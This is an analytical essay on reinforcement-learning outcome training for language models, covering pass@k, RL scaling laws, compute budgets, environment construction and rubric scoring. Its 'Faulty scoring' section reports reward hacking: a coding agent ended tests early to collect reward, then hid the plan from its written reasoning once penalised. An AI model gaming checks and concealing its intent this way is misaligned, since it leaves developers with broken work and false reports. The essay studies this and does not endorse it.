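A combination can only earn a reward once the model has tried it. If a base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The other groups provide no training signal, so the trainer would need to generate about 63 groups, on average, to get one it can learn from. The same model has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1024), so it would probably count as able to solve the problem on the test that Yue and colleagues used, even though the problem is almost useless for training.

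Suppose that the task has two equally hard halves. The model completes each with a probability of 3.2%, which gives 0.1% for the whole. The trainer has several ways of getting more out of its rollouts:

| What the trainer does | Attempts that earn a reward | Groups of 16 that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only the finished task | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Starts from a stronger pretrained model that succeeds once in 50 attempts | 2% | 28% |
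| Gives partial credit for the first half | 3.2% | 40% |
| Sets one half as a task of its own | 3.2% | 40% |
| Returns to the whole task once the model completes each half 50% of the time | 25% | 99% |

Starting with easier tasks makes the hard one trainable, if someone can divide it into them. Partial credit has a similar effect, but the model may learn to earn the credit for the first half of the task and neglect the second. Improving the pretrained model requires no knowledge of the task, which is one reason progress in pretraining and progress in RL are hard to separate. A model that succeeds more often at the start also learns more from each hour of outcome training.

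Developers can also sample more attempts. A group of 512 attempts contains a success about 40% of the time, but it takes 32 times as much compute as a group of 16. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on such trade-offs that used about 120,000 GPU-hours. With larger groups, the trained model could solve more of the problems that the starting model rarely or never solved. On easier problems, larger groups mainly made success more consistent. Increasing the group size stopped helping beyond a certain point, much as fitted curves of performance against training compute level off.

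Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve, using five open models. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They then trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of what it could solve, ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle twice. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with plain RL.

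Results varied widely around that second average. Plain RL raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, but lowered a Llama model's on an easier benchmark from 74% to 55%. So whether ordinary outcome training widens a model's range depends on the model. The 9.8-point gain also came partly from ideas in the stronger model's solutions, though only a few of those solutions were needed to make some previously hopeless problems trainable.

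### From reliable steps to new tasks

Even if outcome training only sharpened existing abilities, agents could still go well beyond what base models can do on long tasks, which require getting many steps right in a row.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, made the argument with a chain of five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 70% per step, the figure is about 17%. With longer chains, even a model that is good at every step can be useless at the whole:

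| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A model that gets 95% of steps right would complete the 300-step task about once in 5 million attempts. It would almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts, so by the pass@k test it lacks the ability. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, the model completes the task about three times in four. It can then do a task it could not do before, without having learned any new kind of step.

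Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and then giving them chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight after training, with an average success rate of 60%. A model that fails 128 times may still have a true success rate of up to about 2%, so the base model could probably have solved some of these chains occasionally. But going from 2% to 60% would be a large change. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously mastered.

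Practice on single steps was enough here, but the models in *OMEGA* could not combine skills they had practised separately. This is probably because the algebra problems state which operations to perform, while the *OMEGA* problems require the solver to work out how two skills fit together. If working out the plan is one of 300 steps and the model never gets it right, doing the other 299 reliably doesn't help.

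Real tasks also violate the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. An early misunderstanding can ruin every later step, which lowers success below the rates in the table. But an agent can also notice and repair its mistakes. If it gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective rate is 99%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 37%. Outcome training in AppWorld taught a model a similar habit, making it less likely to give up after a failed command. How success falls with task length in practice has to be measured.

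Pass@1 is also the figure that matters most in a real environment. Pass@256 measures what a model can do when it gets 256 tries and something reliably picks out the one that worked. A company can't let an agent negotiate the same contract 256 times and keep the best result, so an employer would mostly want training to make occasional successes dependable. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found would matter more for unfamiliar work, where the approach that usually worked in training may be wrong.

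### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several well-known open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down these proofs before, so they refute a crude version of the sharpening claim, in which a model can only reproduce solutions contained in its training text.

The more careful version of the sharpening view, that a base model could have found the same solution with enough attempts, is still defensible. A base model that knows the relevant lemmas may have a tiny chance of combining them correctly. Mathematics is unusually well suited to exploiting tiny chances because software can check a formal proof. If a model finds a proof once in a million attempts, a system that makes a million attempts and checks them all will succeed about 63% of the time. Much of that success would be due to the search, along with the pretraining that made it possible.

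Developers have published too little about their training to determine how much pretraining, outcome training and search each contributed to the proofs. These results show that larger systems combining all three can exceed the limits measured on small open models in 2025, but they don't establish that outcome training supplied the new ideas or that the same methods would work where nothing can check the result. A developer could test whether outcome training supplied the ideas by giving the base model the same tools, proof checker and number of attempts.

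## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

The scaling argument also assumes that spending more on outcome training will keep bringing worthwhile gains. Developers want to predict those gains before they pay for, say, ten times as much training. Researchers make such predictions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for pretraining, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. The error follows a power law, so each doubling of compute cuts it by about the same proportion. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) explain why scaling laws for RL took longer. An RL agent learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, while the text used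 in pretraining stays the same. Prediction error also means the same thing throughout pretraining, but people design rewards case by case, so the average reward may stall for a long time and then leap.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a scaling law for outcome training after more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they described the pass rate R after an amount of compute C as:

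R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cₘ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B determines how steeply the pass rate climbs around the midpoint. The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted the curve to the average pass rate. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the pass rate rises fast and irregularly during that period.

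The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out a little more of the early data lowered that prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run did level off near 65%.

Two of their runs show how the curve works. They differed mainly in batch size, the amount of data behind each update. With a batch size of 768, the fitted values were A = 0.610, Cₘ = 2,542 and B = 1.92. With 2,048, they were A = 0.645, Cₘ = 10,909 and B = 1.70. Suppose that the model starts with a pass rate of 30%. After 10,000 GPU-hours with the smaller batch, (2,542 / 10,000)^1.92 is 0.072, so the model has made 1 / 1.072, or 93%, of its eventual gain of 31 percentage points. Its pass rate is about 59%. The same calculation gives:

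| GPU-hours | Pass rate, smaller batch | Pass rate, larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared the two batch sizes at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller one, but the larger one performs better in any run longer than about 38,000 GPU-hours. Returns also shrink quickly near the performance ceiling. With the larger batch, doubling compute from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds more than 9 points, while doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 adds less than 2.

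### What moves the ceiling

Some of the changes that raised the ceiling were mundane. The software that writes attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing *DAPO*'s update formula also helped, as did tuning its limit on how far one step can raise a token's probability. Allowing attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. A much larger model had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

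Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how the trainer averages over tokens, how it scales the advantages, and whether it drops problems the model has mastered. The distinction isn't strict, though. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, undoing any single choice moved the ceiling by no more than about 2 points. For example, the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the final recipe but still helped the larger one.

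A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the recipe's longest run closely matched the next 50,000, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the larger model's run stayed accurate up to 45,000. But these forecasts extended to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curves. They are useful for deciding whether to let a run continue, but much less useful for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute.

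The ceiling is also specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. A developer can change any of the three, so levelling off at 61% doesn't mean that RL can't produce further gains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that RL scaling laws take the starting model as given, so they don't show how more pretraining would change the curve. There is some evidence that more pretraining helps. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a coding agent from the software company Cursor, reports that lowering the model's prediction error before RL improved its performance after RL.

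### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer who has settled on a model and a budget still has to decide how to spend it. Cheng and colleagues measured the budget in attempts:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

With about a million attempts and 32 problems per batch, a trainer could make 8 attempts at each problem and update the model 4,096 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it only 64 times. Making fewer attempts per problem gave faster early progress, but that progress levelled off sooner, so the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512 and stopped there, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. On problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off earlier. Making very many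 attempts per problem used too much of the budget on problems that the model still couldn't solve.

Large groups help partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Even in the easier set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. With more attempts per problem, the gains were more even across problems. The number of problems per batch mattered less, as long as it wasn't too small.

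Khatri and colleagues found that group size made almost no difference when they held the total batch constant, but they only tried sizes from 8 to 32. The largest useful group size also depended on the number of training problems, and extra compute helped less when there were few. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell from 512 to 256 because the model began to overfit.

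### Predictable Elo, unpredictable scores

Zheng and colleagues tested whether RL scales predictably in two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and Craftax, in which the player explores, fights and descends through dungeons. Their agents were small networks trained from scratch, with no pretraining on text.

The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts. In Starpilot, a curve fitted to small runs extrapolated badly, and in Craftax the curve didn't fit well even on the small runs. The researchers therefore compared agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. They gave each pair of agents the same set of levels, counted the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results. Elo rose by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size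 would beat its opponent on nearly four levels in five.

The trend was fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At ten times that amount, its predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times, they were about 11 points too high in both games. The trained agent still reached 54.0% of the maximum score in Craftax. The previous published best was 20.6%, achieved with far less experience.

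Craftax also shows why scores can be erratic. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. During that switch, a smaller network temporarily outperformed a larger one, probably because the agent was replacing one skill with another and didn't need extra capacity. An agent that does many kinds of work could go through similar reversals.

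Elo avoids the problem by measuring only which agent did better, but this also makes it a weak forecast of useful work. A company deciding whether to let an agent file its taxes needs to know how often the return will be correct, and an agent could beat its predecessor four times in five while still getting most returns wrong.

### From short problems to long jobs

The mathematics experiments scored single responses, and Khatri and colleagues left agents that act over many turns to future work. Older research on games, which *Elastic Horizon* (2026) summarises, gives a hint about such agents. In 2023, Hilton and colleagues found that lengthening a task changed the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. Longer tasks needed more compute by some fixed factor, but performance improved at the same rate with each further multiplication of compute.

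The experiment with longer responses gave a similar result. Raising the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, more than fourfold, but barely changed the steepness, which stayed at about 1.9. If long agent tasks behave this way, training on them will take a lot of compute, but the returns won't necessarily be worse. This is weak evidence, because the problems themselves didn't get longer and 32,000 tokens is still short for an agent.

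Experiments suggest that agents' performance depends on more than compute, so a scaling law fitted to one fixed set of mathematics problems leaves out several of the factors that matter most for agents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted separate scaling laws for the number of environments, tasks and attempts, in areas including software, web browsing and tool use. Performance improved most steeply with more environments, then with more tasks, and least with more attempts at the same tasks. Dividing the compute budget accordingly made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of adding attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that success at travel planning rose as the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, though the size of the gain depended on the design of the reward.

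Long attempts also make training unstable. In the mathematics experiments, training typically broke down and didn't recover once 10% to 15% of attempts hit the length limit. Agents run out of steps too, and raising the limit to prevent this uses more compute because attempts run longer.

### The cost of one score

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In pretraining, every token provides a lesson, and he put its information content at about 3 bits once training is well under way. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to finish the whole attempt to receive a single answer. If it passes with probability p, the information in that answer is:

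−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt passed or failed provides at most 1 bit of information if the model passes half the time, 0.29 bits if it passes 5% of the time and 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. An attempt of a million tokens, which Ord considered a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour or two, provides about 3 million times less per token than pretraining.

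These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, whereas much of what pretraining text contains is trivia, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt. RL has worked, so the calculation can't measure how much it improves a model. Ord suspected that RL would make models narrower, so that they become very good at what they practise but improve less elsewhere.

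The time each attempt takes also limits training. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes under two minutes, and a trainer that waits for each batch to finish could make 1,000 updates in about 28 hours. With attempts of a million tokens, each batch takes nearly three hours, and the same 1,000 updates would take about 116 days. More chips would allow more attempts at once but wouldn't make any one attempt finish sooner.

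Trainers can avoid some of the waiting. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues preferred, the model keeps writing while the trainer updates it, and the new parameters are swapped in partway through an attempt. They let training run up to eight updates ahead. If that also worked for million-token attempts, the 116 days would shrink to about two weeks. Chips also tend to be less busy in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes in its cost estimates that chips do useful work at 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pretraining.

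### The argument that the gains were a one-time ramp

If RL is so inefficient, its rapid progress since 2024 needs an explanation. The ramp argument is that RL started out as a tiny part of training, so developers could multiply it many times at little cost. Once it becomes a large part, each further multiplication is expensive:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
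|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

The research group Epoch AI made an early version of the argument in *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months after o1. Epoch AI pointed out that at this pace, RL compute would match the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress might slow too. Epoch AI also listed reasons this prediction could be wrong, including better algorithms and data.

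In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI had released with o1. Letting the model write 100 times as much when answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later graph covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

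One possible reason is that RL also makes a model's attempts longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates.

Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. He thought another millionfold increase would bring a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but would multiply the total cost by about a million. In October, he expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. By November, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he argued, most gains would have to come from letting models write more for each answer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

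Others drew the same conclusion from measured progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that models complete half the time. According to an early 2026 forecast based on METR's data, this horizon had gone from doubling every 7 months to doubling about every 3.5 because of the expansion of RL. The forecast was for growth to slow during 2026 and return to the 7-month pace in 2027. Even so, two years at the faster pace would have left models with horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

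Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with much of Ord's account but doubted the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had read it off a few points on graphs, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change how fast performance rises with compute. The recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as plain GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. The cost of reaching any given level of performance was also falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

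### Progress in 2026

METR's measurements showed no slowdown by December 2026, so on this measure the forecast of slower growth during 2026 was wrong. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The forecast for 2027 cannot be checked yet.

RL compute still can't grow tenfold every few months once it takes up most of the training budget. The expected slowdown may not have appeared because many developers hadn't reached that point. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5% of its pretraining compute, and that the Chinese developer Qwen was at about 5%. Going from 5% to 100% is a twentyfold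 increase, which would take five months at the pace from o1 to o3, or about 16 months at tenfold a year.

Published estimates of RL compute as a share of pretraining compute are uncertain. Khatri and colleagues put RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, while Epoch AI put RL for the closely related R1 at about 20%.

Another explanation is that progress doesn't depend as heavily on multiplying RL compute as the argument assumes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model that received 20 times as much RL as its predecessor, from the same pretrained model. Training after pretraining took more compute than the pretraining itself, and the model's coding kept improving. This is only one company's account of its own benchmark, but it suggests that gains needn't stop when RL uses more compute than pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company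 is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Pretraining could still bring gains elsewhere too. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and expected faster progress now that it had fixed its problems with pretraining.

These explanations have different implications for 2027. If RL was still a small part of most budgets in 2026, the slowdown may just be late. If it was already a large part and progress continued anyway, better algorithms, better environments and larger pretrained models must have made up the difference, and the ramp argument is much weaker. The leading developers don't publish the figures that would show which explanation is right. I expect each is partly right, and that some companies could probably no longer multiply RL compute at little extra cost while others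 were still catching up.

METR's tasks also mostly involve software, where RL has been easiest to apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

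## Which tasks can be practised, and whether the skill carries over

Outcome training has worked best in programming and mathematics, partly because models can practise them easily. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy gave three conditions for such practice: a trainer must be able to reset the environment for a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each attempt automatically.

Fixing a bug in a disposable container meets all three conditions. A lawsuit meets only the last, because a program could look up the verdict, but nobody can argue the same case again before the same judge with one argument changed.

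Developers can train agents directly on tasks like bug fixing, but agents will need skills that carry over from other practice to handle tasks like lawsuits.

### Repeatable practice

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that repeatable practice, which he calls grindability, matters as much as a checkable result. His example is computer use, in which an agent uses the same screens a person would. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy or submitted a tax return, yet computer use improved more slowly than coding. Patel argues that this is because a thousand agents can't practise the same Amazon checkout, since Amazon would detect and block them.

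Models need repetition because they learn so little from each result. Suppose one way of arguing a certain kind of lawsuit wins 55% of the time and another wins 50%. By the usual statistical standards, you would need about 1,600 comparable cases for each approach to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A trainer with an accurate simulator could run those cases in parallel, but a law firm might not see that many in decades, and the law would change in the meantime.

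Patel acknowledges that computer use is an imperfect example. Pretraining includes much less good visual data than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so some of the delay may have come from poor vision rather than lack of practice.

Even a simulated website takes work before an agent can practise on it at scale. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They first had to rewrite it so that one server could run many browsers at once, and add a reset that restored every site after each attempt. They also fixed memory leaks in two other simulated worlds, one of which had been crashing during training.

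Agents had become a good deal better at using computers by late 2026. OSWorld tests them on 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model scored 83.4% on the corrected version, compared with 72.4% for people. Scores are lower on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, but computer use had more room left to improve.

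This doesn't refute Patel, who expected computer use to improve quickly once AI systems could build faithful copies of applications. Developers were already buying copies made by people. But better vision would have produced the same improvement. Rapid progress in a field that has clear results but can't be copied for practice, such as winning elections, would be much stronger evidence against him.

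### How developers build environments

Copying applications seems affordable at reported prices, at least for ordinary websites, although Patel calls it labour-intensive and hard to scale. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a site often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for a leading developer, and the same copies can train later models. More than 35 companies now sell environments. Some environments combine copies of several products, so an agent might be halfway through writing code when it gets a simulated Slack message requesting a different feature.

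Developers can make programming exercises from work that people have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, does this with old code changes on GitHub. Its pipeline started with about 450,000 proposed changes and kept those that had been accepted, described a problem clearly and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and software ran the tests in a container. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the human fix, and the fix made all the failing tests pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5% of the original changes.

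Developers can get more tasks from the same projects by adding bugs. SWE-smith has a language model insert subtle errors into working code, reverses old fixes, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes an existing test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed replication training as a way to make longer tasks. An agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. An early task might be to replicate an obscure encryption tool with 10,000 lines of code, and later ones could involve websites, professional software or games. A trainer can check the new program by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Because one early mistake can spoil the result,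 the agent has to read carefully, notice its errors and persist through a task that might take a person months.

Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice developers would need. DeepSeek's R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take one person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Using as much compute for RL as for pretraining a frontier model would take about a thousand times as much RL compute as R1 used. If developers reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need roughly 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues rounded this up to 10,000 years and compared that to the total effort behind *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008.

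If the tasks in SWE-rebench took a person two hours each, the collection would provide about five years of practice, and developers would need about 2,000 collections like it. They could use fewer by having models attempt each task more times, although Cheng and colleagues found that models overfit sooner when trained on fewer problems.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of replication. Comprehensive tests are hard to write, and programmers rarely need to reproduce existing software exactly. Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the idea, since their company, Mechanize, builds environments for AI developers.

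Outside software, developers rely more on experts such as accountants, doctors and lawyers, who write tasks and example solutions and specify what should earn a reward. Software engineers then build the environment around the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts for this work typically last at least three months. Adding tasks from a new profession is therefore slower and more expensive than adding more bugs from GitHub.

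AI systems can write tasks too. Huang and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which one model uses a second model's uncertainty to propose problems near the limit of what the second can solve. Such problems suit GRPO, because a model trained this way learns most when about half of its attempts at a problem succeed. The answers are hard to check, though, because a model that writes both a problem and its solution can get both wrong.

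### Scoring by rubric or model judge

Huang and colleagues point out that RL has mostly advanced in fields where problems are hard to solve but answers are easy to check. No program can test a business plan or a piece of medical advice, however. In policy-making or healthcare, tasks are easy to think of, but checking the result may take an expert's judgement or years of waiting.

Developers partly get around this with rubrics. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a number of points. A second language model, the judge, reads the agent's work and decides which items it satisfies. In the simplest scheme:

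reward = points for the items satisfied / total points

Suppose the task is to write a memo on whether to buy a factory. The expert's rubric gives 5 points for noticing that the lease ends in two years, 3 for using the right tax rate, and 2 for putting the recommendation on the first page. A memo that gets the tax rate and layout right but misses the lease scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. A memo that satisfies every item scores 1, even if its recommendation is bad for a reason the expert didn't think of. An insightful point that isn't in the rubric earns no credit.

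Rubrics therefore suit tasks where professionals largely agree on what a good result looks like and can describe it in advance. They are less useful when quality can only be judged from the consequences. A judge is also vulnerable to reward hacking, as the reward models in RLHF are.

Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, though some companies were trying to have models write them. They expected model-written rubrics to become more reliable as models improved. Such rubrics would make practice in new fields much cheaper, but the scores would depend on what the models already understood about those fields.

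### Faulty scoring

Programs that check answers can be wrong too. If one of the two passing attempts in the earlier bug example had checked for the test's empty file and skipped it instead of fixing the bug, GRPO would have rewarded it as much as the real fix. SWE-rebench's checks wouldn't necessarily catch this, because they confirm that the correct fix passes, not that incorrect ones fail.

Agents find such loopholes during training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding agent that learned to get the reward by ending the program before all the tests had run. When they penalised the agent for mentioning such plans in its written reasoning, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

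The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose that a scoring program accepts every correct attempt but also accepts 2% of the incorrect ones:

| Attempts that really succeed | Attempts wrongly accepted | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 66% |

A scoring program that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore give most of its rewards to failed attempts on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are the tasks developers most want the model to learn from. The program's error rate also rises if the agent gets better at finding the program's mistake. Longer tasks are likely to raise the error rate further, because the program has more to check.

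Scoring programs can also reject correct work. According to gentic.news, the July 2025 rebuild of OSWorld fixed more than 300 bugs in its tasks. Such a bug can make a task impossible to pass and therefore useless for training.

Developers can reduce both kinds of error. AppWorld, the simulated phone on which Chen and colleagues trained their agent, checks that the agent made the requested changes and no others. An agent asked to pay Alice would fail if it sent money to everyone called Alice. Checks like this take effort to write, so reliable scoring may come to limit training on long tasks more than compute does.

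Forecasters should be cautious about scores from environments that resemble training environments, because the scoring can be faulty. An agent that has learned to pass the tests without solving the task may score highly, then do the same in a live repository and leave a bug for someone to find later. This is a reason to expect progress in real work to trail progress on benchmarks, perhaps by more as tasks get longer.

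### The GPT-3 analogy

Developers will never build a practice version of every task, so optimistic forecasts depend on skills carrying over to tasks that agents haven't practised. Barnett and colleagues argue that they could, by analogy with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on such a wide range of text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than models fine-tuned for them.

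They argue that RL in 2025 was at the stage language models had been at before GPT-3. Developers trained on a small number of environments, and the resulting skills broke down outside them. Training on thousands of diverse environments should produce agents that adapt quickly to new tasks.

The weak point in the analogy is the supply of data. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the internet already held text about nearly every subject, but environments have to be built, and the cheapest ones to build are in software. Ten thousand years of replicating programs would give a model an enormous amount of practice, but in only one profession. Barnett and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, and they expect that models trained this way might still be poor at management and at planning outside software.

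Patel objects that fields such as business, politics and litigation produce few results, produce them slowly, and can't be replayed. He also sees a hint of weak transfer in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short inputs can get worse on long ones. Patel asks why skill would carry over from office tasks to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He allows that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a network can have trouble with long inputs for technical reasons that have little to do with planning.

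People can't repeat an election a thousand times either. They combine general skills with what they have read and heard about other campaigns, and models get much of the same reading in pretraining. Much of the work in a lawsuit, for example, also breaks down into parts that agents can practise, such as finding precedents, drafting a motion or predicting the other side's reply. But agents can't practise judging how much each part contributed to winning. If that judgement accounts for most of the difference between a good lawyer and a great one, agents could do most of a law firm's work while people still decide the strategy.

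Whether the optimists are right depends on how well models generalise. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. A second student practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. On this view, training models in more environments mostly gives them more of the first student's kind of practice.

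One reply is that inefficient training doesn't matter much, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, what matters is how fast the finished model learns within a session. Models have clearly improved at this since Sutskever's remark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose goals and rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation.

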